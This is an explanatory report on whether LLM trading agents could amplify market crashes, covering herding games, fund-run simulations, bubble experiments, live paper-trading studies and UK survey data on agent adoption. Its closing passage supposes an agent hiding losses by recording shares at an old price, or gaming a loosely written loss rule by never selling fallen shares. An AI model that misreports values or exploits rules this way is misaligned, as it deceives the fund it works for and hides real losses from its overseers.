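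In Hansen and Lee's price simulations, these errors were rare but could be large. They simulated 100 trades in the slow-price market 1,000 times, with traders making each kind of decision as often as they had in the experiment. In the typical run, the agents that knew when to herd brought the price to its true value faster than either the original agents or the professionals. The price ended within 0.13 of the true value in three-quarters of runs, but in the worst run it was off by 99.99, almost the maximum the rules allow. The original agents did not have this problem, and in the fast-price version they quickly brought prices close to the true value even when professionals made up half the market. This result is the study's strongest support for the steadying view, although it assumes that neither group changes its behaviour in response to the other.

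A crowd can cause trouble even when it is right. Depositors are right to leave an insolvent bank, but if they all withdraw their money in one afternoon, the bank must sell assets at whatever price it can get. Those sales can lower the value of healthy banks' assets. Hansen and Lee therefore argued that markets may be more stable when traders act on their own signals, even if some could earn more by following others.

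### Runs on a fund

Investors can also destabilise a market by withdrawing their money from a fund, and whether they should do so depends directly on what others do. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested AI investors in a standard model of this problem. Fifty investors each hold one share in a fund. Thirty of them choose whether to redeem it now for £1 (the model itself has no currency) or wait, and the other twenty always wait. To pay out £1 at short notice, the fund has to sell assets worth £1.25. The investors who wait share what is left, and their return depends on θ (theta), the strength of the fund's investments. If W investors redeem:

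**payoff from waiting = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)**

Suppose θ is 0.6. If nobody redeems, waiting pays £1.20, so redeeming is a mistake. If the other 29 active investors all redeem, waiting pays only 79p. The two choices are equally good when 20 others redeem, so each investor's best choice depends on how many others they expect to redeem. Whatever the others do, redeeming is best when θ is below 0.5, and waiting is best when θ is above about 0.77.

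Some of the AI investors were Q-learners, simple programs that learn by trial and error. A Q-learner keeps a score for redeeming and a score for waiting. After each round, it moves the chosen action's score a tenth of the way towards the payoff. It often experiments at first, but later almost always takes the action with the higher score. When payoffs were certain, the Q-learners all redeemed from weak funds and stayed in strong ones, switching at a θ of about 0.56.

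The researchers then made waiting risky without changing its average payoff. They made θ the probability that the fund succeeded, and investors who had waited got nothing if it failed. The Q-learners now redeemed far too often, even from funds so strong that waiting was the best choice regardless of what other investors did.

With θ at 0.8, waiting pays £1.60 on average if nobody redeems. One failure cuts the Q-learner's score for waiting from 1.60 to 1.44, and five in a row cut it to 0.94, below the certain £1 from redeeming. The chance of five straight failures is only about 1 in 3,000, but training lasted 500,000 rounds. After such a streak, the Q-learner redeems and rarely tries waiting again, so the low score is seldom corrected. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will avoid cold ones too. Each redemption also lowers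 the payoff for those who wait, which makes them more likely to redeem, so programs without emotions can produce something very like a panic.

LLM investors avoided this trap. Anand and colleagues gave the same description of the fund to 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1 model, none of which could see what the others chose. The copies calculated average payoffs, and the risk of failure barely changed their decisions. They all redeemed from weak funds and stayed in strong ones.

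The copies split when θ was between those extremes. With θ at 0.55, waiting was the better choice only if no more than 13 others redeemed, and the copies mostly worked this out correctly. But they had no common basis for guessing what the others would do. Some waited because they expected everyone to settle on the best joint outcome. Others redeemed because they expected caution, treated each choice as a coin toss or guarded against the worst case. A partial run does less damage than a full one, but a regulator could not have predicted its size from the fund's finances.

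The split became predictable when each copy received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ instead of the true figure. These small differences gave the copies a shared way to reason about one another. They all assumed that the others would redeem below some cutoff, and total redemptions closely matched the theory.

### Trading alike without copying

Much of the argument that AI agents could steady markets depends on their tendency not to herd. But thirty funds can sell on the same bad news without copying one another. *Herding, Momentum, and Reversal in China's A-Share Market* (2026) calls this unintentional herding. Hansen and Lee called it "spurious herding" and excluded it from their study.

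Their game excludes errors from a shared source, because every trader draws a separate signal. Suppose the asset is worth 100, and eight traders decide at the same moment, at a price of 50. Each has a 30% chance of drawing a misleading blue signal, so the chance that all eight sell is 0.3⁸, or about 1 in 15,000. If all eight instead ask the same LLM to read the same company announcement, and it misreads 30% of announcements in the same way each time, the chance that all eight sell by mistake is 30%. In both cases every trader follows the signal they received, so a test for herding in the strict sense would find none.

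Hansen and Lee accepted this point in the 2026 version. They wrote that if traders used AI to interpret information, their signals could become more alike and markets more correlated.

Agents that trade on an estimate of value would still limit the damage. In the game, an agent with a blue signal values the asset at 30, so it stops selling when the price falls to 30 and buys below that. This would keep a shared mistake from growing into a spiral of selling, unless lenders or loss limits forced the agents to keep selling, as the Bank fears. But it would not correct the mistake. If the asset is really worth 100 and every agent values it at 30, none of them will buy it at 40.

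The fund experiment shows that agents can agree completely without copying one another. Outside the middle range, the 30 copies of R1 all made the same choice, even though they could not see what the others chose. Redeeming from a weak fund was the best choice for each of them, but a count of the orders would have looked the same as herding.

Copies of a model can also make the same mistake at the same time. Hansen and Lee reversed the usual meaning of colours, so that red stood for good news and green for bad. Claude 3.5 then bought on bad news and sold on good news in every decision, and Llama 3 began to herd. Claude 3.7 was largely unaffected, which suggests that better models may make fewer such errors. A single fund using Claude 3.5 would have lost money, but if funds across the market had used it, prices would have moved in the wrong direction.

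Agents may copy opinions even if they do not copy trades. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on LLM trading agents, discusses the Fed result alongside an experiment called Fin-Bias, in which models copied analysts' ratings in their prompts. If many agents read the same ratings, one downgrade could make them all sell, even if they paid no attention to one another.

There is less evidence on whether agents are more alike than the people they would replace. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) compared agents with people in a forecasting game. Like people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents followed price trends in a market resembling a speculative one, but the agents' strategies varied less. The researchers ran those models in early 2024, and each group contained copies of only one model, so the result is weak evidence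 about a market of newer and more varied agents.

Trading alike is not always harmful, either. Cook cited research in which high-frequency algorithms reacting independently to a common signal caused excess volatility and mispricing. She also cited studies in which their correlated trading brought prices into line with the news sooner, without adding volatility. If the supermarket chain really is in trouble, thirty agents selling within a minute may bring its shares to the right price before many people have overpaid for them. Selling together is dangerous when the agents have misread the news, or when they push the price well below what the news justifies.

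## What happens when AI agents trade in simulated markets

In a simulated market, researchers set the true value of a share, so they can measure how far its price is from that value. The true value of a real share is unknown, so when agents sell together it is hard to tell whether they have corrected its price or distorted it. Researchers can also rerun the same simulated market with different agents. Several teams have used simulated markets to test whether LLM agents trade alike, and whether prices become less stable when they do.

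### How a simulated market works

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Lopez-Lira built a stock market for agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, usually eight at a time. Its only share pays a dividend each round, either $0.40 or $2.40 with equal probability, which averages $1.40. Cash earns 5% interest a round. The share's fair value is the amount of cash that would earn the same income:

**fair value = average dividend / interest rate = $1.40 / 0.05 = $28**

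Each agent has standing instructions that describe what kind of trader to be. Every round it also receives recent prices, its cash and share balances, dividend details, and the order book, which lists other agents' offers to buy and sell. In one example, the last price was $29. An agent instructed to act as a speculator worked out that the share was worth $28 and offered to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50. The program shuffles the agents' orders so that no agent gains from going first, matches buyers with sellers, and updates the price from the resulting trades.

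Other researchers replace the order book with a formula. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, moved the price according to the balance of orders:

**new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of agents**

Here δ (delta) is small in a deep market, where many others are ready to trade, and large in a thin one. If 20 agents together order 40 more shares than they offer for sale, the price rises by 1 when δ is 0.5 and by 4 when δ is 2.

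In the forecasting game that Saxena and colleagues ran, agents place no orders at all. Each of six agents forecasts the next price, and the program sets the current price as if pension funds had traded on those forecasts:

**price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05**

The asset pays a dividend of 3 and cash earns 5%, so fair value is 60. If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast 100, the price is 98, so their forecasts almost come true even though fair value is still 60.

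### More capable models were more alike

Before running a market, Ross and colleagues measured how similarly LLMs respond to the same situation. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. (The paper's appendix lists eight models, from Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have overtaken all of them.)

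Agents that all buy an underpriced share do no harm, because their purchases correct the price. The researchers therefore removed the part of each decision that the gap between price and value explained, and compared what was left. Suppose a share worth 120 trades at 100, and two agents each buy 20 shares because it is cheap. Each then buys five more because the price has been rising. The comparison covers only the extra five. The formula for similar agents from the Bank's argument applies to these extra trades, with r now the average correlation between them. For the average trade instead of the total, it becomes:

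**variance of the average extra trade = (1 − r) · s² / N + r · s²**

Adding agents shrinks (1 − r) · s² / N towards zero but leaves r · s² unchanged. In the experiment, s² was 0.021 and r · s² was 0.010, so r was about 0.5. With r at 0.5, even a very large number of models is equivalent to only about two independent ones.

The correlation was higher between more capable models. Ross and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. They used each pair's average capability and whether the same company had made both models to predict how similar the two would be, for all 21 possible pairs. Together, these two factors accounted for 58% of the variation between pairs using MMLU-Pro and 47.5% using the ratings. Average capability predicted similarity, but having the same maker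 had no detectable effect.

If that holds generally, funds could not make the market much safer by buying models from different companies. But the evidence is weak. With seven models from that list, at most three of the 21 pairs can have shared a maker, which is too few to rule out an effect. Each model also appears in six pairs, so one unusual model could shift the whole result. The extra trades were also not necessarily mistakes, since two good models may agree about a price trend because both identified it correctly.

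### Agreement helped until the information was wrong

Ross and colleagues then put three models, one at a time, into a market for 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. The LLM agents received a slightly inaccurate signal of this value and traded alongside "noise traders", simple programs that buy and sell at random.

The pricing error is the average distance between the price and the true value. For all three models, it fell steadily as LLM agents replaced noise traders. The table compares the models when they made up the whole market.

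| Model | Shares ordered per point of mispricing | Pricing error | Orders in the right direction, misleading commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 (Flash Lite, then Flash for the commentary test) | 1.51 | 1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 | 42% |

Sonnet, the most capable of the three, left the largest error because it traded most cautiously. Ross and colleagues also say, without giving figures, that LLM agents made the worst moments of instability more severe even as they improved prices on average.

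LLM agents made pricing worse when they all read the same misleading commentary. In each round, the researchers showed the agents eight short pieces of market commentary. When these were generic and pointed in different directions, all three models still priced the asset better than noise traders did, and every order they placed pushed the price in the right direction. In the misleading version, all eight pieces claimed that the value signal was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. The pricing error then rose with the share of LLM agents. When they made up the whole market, the error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone.

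In round 33, for example, the true value jumps to 120 while the price is still near 100, so an agent should buy. But an agent that believes the commentary takes 25–30% off the signal, gets a value between 84 and 90, and sells. Every other agent has read the same eight pieces and makes the same mistake, so no informed agent is left to buy from them.

This is good evidence that LLM agents can switch from correcting prices to distorting them without any change in the agents themselves, but weaker evidence that they are more dangerous than the traders they would replace. Noise traders cannot read the commentary, so it could not mislead them. Human fund managers who saw eight unanimous warnings every day, with little means of checking them, might have sold too. The commentary also told the agents what figure to use, as well as misinforming them, and each setting was run only three times.

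### Bubbles without any news

The market in that experiment went badly wrong only with false commentary, but in the game that Saxena and colleagues ran, some models produced bubbles even though nothing happened to the asset. The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times fair value, for at least three periods. Groups made up of a single model formed a bubble in every run when that model was o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think or Qwen3-14B, and in 40% of runs when it was Qwen3-32B. With OLMO-Think, the price typically peaked near 950, almost the highest the rules allowed.

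Models of middling capability were the most prone to bubbles. Weaker models did not extrapolate price rises aggressively enough to start one. The three steadiest models, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, correctly estimated the asset's value at about 60 and kept forecasting that price. Qwen3-14B stopped forming bubbles when the researchers switched off its reasoning mode.

On this evidence, a market of the best models would be calm. But real funds will not all use the same model, so Saxena and colleagues also ran a market with six different ones. Two were prone to bubbles, two had always stayed near 60 when trading only with copies of themselves, and two were somewhat inaccurate but had never formed a bubble. A bubble formed in 26 of the 50 runs. Six of those runs were fairly calm in the first half, so early calm did not rule out a later bubble.

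The scoring rule helps explain why a minority could move the whole market. Agents earned up to 1,300 points a period for accurate forecasts, and nothing if they missed by more than 7. If two agents forecast 300 and the other four forecast 60, the average forecast is 140 and the price is 136. The four are right about the asset's value, but they miss the price by 76 and earn nothing, so they have a reason to start following the trend. When they do, the price rises further.

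The researchers put the steadier models, one at a time, in a market with five copies of the bubble-prone Qwen3-14B to see how they adapted. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash began by forecasting 60, then abandoned that forecast.

| Sixth agent | Periods for the bubble to peak | Periods for the price to halve afterwards | Sixth agent's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 | – |
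| GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 | 320 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 | 536 |

GPT-5 Mini blended the trend with its estimate of fair value, which slowed the bubble. Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict what the other agents would forecast. It earned far more, and the bubbles became sharper, mainly because they burst faster. An agent pursuing its own reward can therefore make prices more volatile, though another capable agent, GPT-5 Mini, made them less volatile while pursuing the same reward. Both agents were rewarded for accurate forecasts, whereas an agent trading for profit might have earned more by betting against the bubble, if it had enough money to wait for the fall.

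In an earlier study, *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) found that LLM agents did not reliably reproduce the large bubbles that people create in a classic trading experiment, and that their strategies varied less than people's. Saxena and colleagues suggested that such results reflected the narrow range of agents researchers had tried.

Some models may have traded steadily partly because their training data described the experiment, whose original version with human participants appeared in 2008. The three steadiest models all showed some sign of recognising the experiment or its findings, and Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the pricing formula, which it had not been given. Recognition cannot be the whole explanation, because o3 also recognised the experiment and formed a bubble every time. It is still a reason to doubt that the steadiest models would be as steady in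 a market their training data didn't cover.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what agents know, whom they trade with and how the price moves.

| Study | What agents know about value | Who trades | What moves the price | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | An inaccurate signal | Copies of one LLM, plus noise traders | Net orders | Agents limited by their cash and shares |
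| Saxena and colleagues | The dividend and interest rate | Copies of one LLM, or a mix | Average forecast | No money or holdings |
| Lopez-Lira | The dividend and interest rate, sometimes fair value too | Copies of GPT-4o with different instructions | Matched orders | Not allowed |

Shared information explains much of why Ross and colleagues got a bad result while Hansen and Lee found that LLM agents herded less than people. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate signal, whereas the misleading commentary in Ross and colleagues' experiment reached every agent at once. In the forecasting game, the agents mainly shared the price, and that was enough to turn two agents' optimism into a bubble.

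Instructions can make copies of the same model behave differently. Lopez-Lira found that GPT-4o acted as a value investor, a trend follower or a market maker when instructed to, and kept to the role even when it lost money. Funds that use the same model therefore need not trade alike if they give it different instructions. Lopez-Lira also warned that similar prompts could make agents respond alike and destabilise prices, a plausible risk that the experiments did not measure.

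The agents' instructions may also explain some of the asymmetry in Lopez-Lira's main price result. When the share started at $14, half its fair value, the price climbed towards $28, but when it started at $56, it was still well above $28 after 15 rounds. This looks like a tendency to tolerate bubbles, but Lopez-Lira told two of the eight agents to be optimistic and none to be pessimistic.

Instructions about when to sell may matter more than the choice of model in a market-wide crash. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated AI agents that manage savings for many clients, using equations instead of live LLMs. Shared opinions made the agents crowd into the same shares, but they mostly sold one share to buy another, so the overall market changed little. The large falls came from rules that triggered automatic sales when volatility rose or a client's losses reached a limit.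 Agents that checked these rules daily produced extreme falls 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as those from a slower automated adviser with identical opinions. Spreading clients across more LLM providers made almost no difference.

Kohli's result follows partly from the assumption that opinions are mainly about which shares to prefer. If every agent decided that shares in general were overpriced, they would all move into cash. Ross and colleagues had only one asset in their market, so any shared opinion moved the whole market. Real markets are somewhere between these cases.

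The same trading behaviour can stabilise prices in a deep market and destabilise them in a thin one. In Ross and colleagues' price formula, δ is larger when the market is thinner. Suppose every agent buys 1.5 shares for each point by which the asset is underpriced, and sells at the same rate when it is overpriced. Each round then multiplies the gap between value and price by 1 − 1.5δ. If δ is 0.5, a gap of 20 shrinks to 5 and then to about 1. If δ is 1, the price overshoots by 10, then falls short by 5, and eventually settles. If δ is 1.5, the price overshoots by 25, then falls short by 31, and the swings keep growing. The agents have correct information and sensible aims in all three cases. Gemini's large orders gave the smallest pricing error in the experiment, but they would be the first to destabilise prices in a thin enough market. The number of agents matters for similar reasons, and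 *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) feeds measured LLM decisions into a simulated market to find how many agents it takes for correlated trading to cause a crash.

The largest difference between these three experiments and the Bank's argument is that the agents in the experiments had no debts. They could wait for prices to recover, so they could not produce the spiral of forced sales that the Bank describes as the last step, however alike they were.

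Simulations that include debt do produce chains of forced sales. *CrashGym* (2026) tests how well LLM agents learn from experiments in artificial crashes. Its program sells some of a borrower's holdings whenever too little of the borrower's own money is left, and one such sale can trigger the next. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) compared two ways of preventing crashes in 500 runs of a simulated Bitcoin market. Reducing borrowing prevented far more crashes than reducing the pressure from traders all trading in the same direction. An LLM supplied assumptions about how traders behave in that study but did not trade, so the result is better evidence about markets than about AI agents. It fits what happened in South Korea and elsewhere in 2026.

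### Project Logos

On 4 June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) announced the experiment Breeden mentioned in her speech. In the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), LLM agents will act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, deciding how to divide money between assets. The BIS, the Bank of England and the Bundesbank will compare the agents with managers that follow fixed rules.

That comparison addresses a weakness in Ross and colleagues' experiment, whose comparison with random traders cannot show whether LLM agents are more alike than the rule-following funds they might replace. Comparing the agents with human managers would also help, but the plans do not include this.

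The researchers intend to study how LLM managers interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time, and which conditions make their decisions more or less correlated. According to a poster for the BIS's *Project Logos*, they will also look for amplification under stress and test interventions that might change the agents' behaviour. They plan to deliver a working prototype and a report, with the simulation's design, a framework for experiments, observations and measures of AI behaviour, and suggestions for further research. The published plans do not name the LLMs or mention borrowing, which would connect the project most directly to the Bank's argument.

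The BIS still lists the project as ongoing and has published no results. The Bank's own test of the idea had started less than a month before Breeden warned about agents acting alike.

### From simulations to live trading

All of these markets are simple. Ross and colleagues acknowledged that theirs had a single asset, a value the agents could not affect and a crude rule for liquidity, and that real institutions would adapt their strategies. A regulator could use such results to decide what to look for in real markets, but not to estimate how much further prices would fall in a crash.

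Some researchers have moved closer to real trading by giving agents live prices and pretend money. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 agents $100,000 each and let them trade US shares for seven days in October 2026. The researchers used four recent models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.6, GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5), with only one model in each group of ten agents. Some groups could read one another's posts or notes, and one group per model worked in isolation.

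All 50 Opus agents bought shares in the chip maker TSMC, including the ten that could not communicate. Five of those ten bought at the same price in the same second. This is correlated trading without herding in the strict sense, and it happened with models much newer than those in the laboratory markets.

In some groups, agents held more similar shares when they could communicate. Pairs of isolated DeepSeek agents held 14% of their money in the same shares on average, excluding a fund that tracks the whole market. In DeepSeek groups that communicated, the figure was 30–40%. For Grok, the overlap was 8% in isolation and 20–44% when agents shared a message board, but Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no consistent increase. Each combination of model and setting had only one group, so chance may explain some of the differences.

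Selling rules spread as well. One Opus agent posted that it would halve its holding in a fund of chip shares if the fund fell more than 2% behind the market in a day while other sectors rallied. Five others in the group repeated the rule within 80 minutes, and all ten eventually adopted it, though nobody had asked them to coordinate. The Bank worries about this kind of common trigger. Simulated orders do not move prices, however, so Fayaz and colleagues could not observe what would happen if the agents all acted on the rule.

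Agents can also agree on buying after prices have fallen. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 US-listed shares, mostly technology companies, between February and November 2026. When all three gave a buy or sell recommendation on the same share, all three recommended buying 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after the market had fallen over the previous month or so. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent ones.

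That figure overstates how alike the models were, because it leaves out days when any of them recommended holding. More than a quarter of DeepSeek's recommendations were to sell, and most of those came when at least one other model recommended neither buying nor selling. Still, three models from different companies shared a strong preference for buying. Agents with that preference might inflate a bubble and would support prices in the fall that followed, at least until they ran out of cash.

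Neither study measured large numbers of agents trading real money. The November 2026 survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found that researchers had studied the risk to the wider financial system almost entirely in simulations. Economists have a standard measure of herding among fund managers, which tests whether more of them are on the same side of a trade than chance would predict. None of the studies in the survey had applied it, or any similar measure, to live trading by AI agents. To do so, researchers would need orders from many firms and would need to know which ones came from agents.

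## How much trading AI agents do today

There is no count of the orders that AI agents place, so the best evidence on how much they trade comes from asking firms how they use AI. The answers suggest that agents choose very few trades at large regulated firms. But those firms use AI widely in the work around trading, and headlines often treat four different uses of AI as one. The supermarket chain's profit warning shows how the four uses differ.

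| Use | What happens after the profit warning | Who chooses the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Older algorithmic trading | A program sells 10,000 shares because the price has dropped 5% | The people who wrote the rule |
| LLM used for research | An LLM summarises the announcement, and a fund manager decides to sell | The fund manager |
| Agent that places orders within limits | The manager tells an agent to sell half the holding by Friday for at least £1.80 a share, and the agent picks the times and amounts | The fund manager |
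| Agent that chooses its strategy | An agent told only to keep the month's losses below 3% decides to sell, and does so | The agent |

Older algorithms already do much of the trading in large markets, so the share of trading done by machines is a poor measure of how much AI agents trade. Breeden's warning is mainly about agents that choose their own strategies.

### What trading firms told the Standards Board

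The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB) published *AI in Trading*, the review that Breeden cited, in February 2026. The review drew on discussions with practitioners at FMSB member firms and sorted the AI they described into three groups. Support tools write research reports or turn a client's chat message into a trade ticket. Input modules forecast prices or trading volumes and pass the results to a conventional trading program. In the third group, AI makes some of the trading program's decisions, such as which exchange to use or how to split a large order. Practitioners mentioned input modules most often.

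In one of the review's illustrative cases, a currency dealer uses LLMs to turn news, central bank data and analysts' reports into a measure of market mood. Other models use that measure to predict prices, and further algorithms set the dealer's quotes and place its orders. Separate controls, which don't use AI, check each order against limits on price, size and total position before it reaches the market. The LLMs don't trade directly because they are too slow.

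FMSB found no trading system that operated with full autonomy and, as far as it knew, no one was using generative AI to trade directly. It argued that people concerned about AI in markets often assume more autonomy than firms allow.

That is reassuring about agents that choose strategies, but it addresses only part of the Bank's concern. Hansen and Lee point out that AI could make traders' signals more alike. This could happen even if no agent places an order, because several dealers' LLMs could feed similar signals into conventional programs. This milder form of the risk may already exist, and the review did not measure how similar signals were across firms.

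The review also considered a more autonomous case, in which two dealers use AI agents that learn from their own trades to set prices for corporate bonds. If the agents had similar designs, both might stop offering to trade at once. An agent might also mistake the effect of its own orders for news and trade faster in response. FMSB thought these were familiar risks of automated trading, but accepted that so much autonomy would make it harder for a firm to show it had tested the system properly.

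### The Bank and FCA survey

The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in finance, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026), on 26 October 2026. According to Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), firms chose whether to take part and had until 31 July to respond. The results therefore describe firms' use of AI that summer.

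DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported survey responses from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Of these, 105 completed the full survey, which asked about agents in detail. The firm counts below are approximate because they are calculated from percentages.

| What firms let their agents do | Share of full responses | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|
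| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing a person's approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and complete actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a firm can have several kinds of agent. None of the percentages is specific to trading. The most common agents helped with office productivity or coding, so a firm could be in the 46% because it has an agent that sorts invoices under fixed rules.

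The survey's most relevant figure for trading is lower. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or expected to within the coming year, for sensitive activities such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. That is about nine firms at most for trading, and some of them may not have started. Agents that execute trades may also be carrying out a person's decisions, so even fewer firms may have agents that choose what to trade.

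The wider survey found that 86% of firms used AI of some kind. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, rightly contrasted this general use with trading.

Surveys that define agents or autonomy more loosely produce much larger numbers. Seers (2026) quoted a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance finding that 52% of finance firms were already using agentic AI. In a global survey summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, over half of firms were experimenting with agents, but only about 21% had moved beyond pilots. In June the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy, CIO Dive reported. About 58% of all the firms therefore had autonomous agents, compared with 2% with broad autonomy in the UK survey.

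The gap depends partly on how "autonomy" is defined. If it includes any action an agent takes within fixed rules, at least 46% of the UK firms would qualify. None of these larger figures shows that agents are trading.

The FPC reached a similar view in its November assessment of financial stability, judging that the use of AI agents was limited in functions that the wider financial system depends on. Business Quarter reported that the committee also wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority and independence. The FPC's judgement does not rule out the use of agents at smaller firms and funds, whose trades might matter to the system only when added together.

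### Where agents already trade

Four of the largest firms, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the hedge fund groups Citadel and Bridgewater, say they do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which summarised a Financial Times report of 13 November.

However, a model that only advises can still largely determine what a fund trades. In 2024 Bridgewater opened a fund of nearly $2 billion that uses machine learning as the main basis for its investment decisions, with people overseeing it. If the overseers approve almost everything the models propose, the fund will trade much as it would without oversight. How often they reject proposals would be a better measure of the models' influence than whether a person makes the final decision.

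AI agents have traded real money using strategies they chose themselves, on a small scale. In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six LLMs $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for just over two weeks. The models decided what to trade, how much to borrow and when to close each position. Two made a profit and four lost money. Their combined $60,000 was far too little to move a large market.

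Individual investors can also set up their own agents. Since 2025 the US broker Alpaca has offered software that lets an LLM place orders for shares, options and cryptocurrencies through a customer's account. A customer could use it to carry out one specific sale or let the model decide the whole strategy. The existence of the service does not show how many people do either.

The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of the UK's FCA, expected early consumer-facing agents to reach the market "in earnest" at the start of 2026. However, when the FCA set out the purpose of its review of AI in retail finance, it said customers were likely to hand more financial decisions to AI "in the future". By November some institutions had restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts, according to Business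 Quarter. Such restrictions would slow the spread of independent agents, but banks and brokers could still offer their own.

### What the percentages leave out

A survey that counts firms gives a small insurer the same weight as a bank that trades billions of pounds a day. The figure that matters for market stability depends on how much each firm trades and how many of its orders agents choose:

**agents' share of trading = sum, over all firms, of (firm's share of trading × share of its orders that agents choose)**

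If two firms out of 100 let agents choose half their orders, the agents' share of all trading depends on the size of those firms. It is 0.1% if each firm accounts for 0.1% of trading, and 15% if the two are large market makers with 15% each. A survey that counts the firms using agents this way would report 2% in both cases.

Trading volume can understate how much agents might try to sell in a crash. Agents that manage £50 billion of long-term savings might trade only 1%, or £500 million, on a normal day. If they all tried to sell half their holdings, that would be £25 billion, fifty times as much. Regulators would therefore need to know how much money agents control as well as how much they trade.

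Many insurers and lenders have little reason to let an agent trade, so including them also lowers the overall percentage. If only 30 of the 105 firms traded actively, and the nine or so firms behind the 9% figure were all among them, about 30% of active traders would be using agents this way. The published percentages are not enough to tell how close this example is to the truth.

The 2% figure is also imprecise. Even if the 105 firms were a random sample, two positive answers would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. But the firms volunteered, so the sample was not random. Firms proud of their AI may have been more likely to respond, while a fund that had found a profitable use for agents would have good reason not to disclose it. DIGIT reported that the Bank and the FCA presented the results as evidence about the firms that took part.

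The survey covered firms that UK authorities regulate, so it missed some traders. Overseas funds and private investors with home-made agents can buy and sell UK assets without answering a UK survey, and US-managed hedge funds do most of the hedge fund borrowing against gilts. The reported policies of Citadel and Bridgewater provide a little information about such funds, but none about smaller or more secretive ones.

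### What would make the risk a present one

On this evidence, a crash made worse by many agents choosing their own trades is a future danger, but firms already share a dependence on outside suppliers. In the October survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of firms said they understood these suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety, according to 凤凰网.

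The three largest providers also accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. This is better evidence that one outage could affect many firms than that their trades are correlated, since two funds can run different models in the same data centre and trade in opposite directions.

The most useful warning sign would be a rise in the share of a market's orders that agents choose. Regulators cannot see this unless orders carry a record of where they came from. The FPC's discussion of customers' agents suggests that such a record might show which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. If firms kept the same information for trades, regulators could count agents' orders and add up the money involved.

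Changes inside large trading firms would be easier to notice. If a major bank or market maker stopped requiring a person to choose or approve its agents' trades, that would matter more than dozens of small firms buying research tools. FMSB said its view of the risk would change if AI systems traded without human supervision, or if AI were built into the controls meant to check them. Customers and competitors might not notice AI in the controls, because the firm's orders could look the same until a control failed.

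Where agents trade also matters. They could start or deepen a fall in prices, even with a small share of overall trading, if they set corporate bond prices or ran funds that borrow heavily against gilts.

To judge whether AI agents had made markets more dangerous, regulators would need to compare the agents' orders with those of people and older algorithms during the same falls in price. A rise in the number of agents would not be enough evidence, because some might buy during a panic. If agents sold together more often or stopped buying sooner, and prices fell further in the markets where they were most active, the Bank would have evidence of the harm Breeden said was possible.

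## Agents that pursue the wrong goal or learn to collude

Agents that act alike can deepen a fall in prices even when each does what its user wants. Breeden also worried about agents whose objectives drift from their original goals or from the aims of public policy. Three things could go wrong, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Suppose the fund that holds supermarket shares tells its agent to keep the month's losses below 3%. The agent might disobey, for example by recording the shares at an old price so that a 5% loss looks like 2%. Or it might follow instructions that the fund wrote badly. If the fund counts a loss only when the agent sells, the agent can stay below 3% by never selling a share that has fallen, while the real losses grow.

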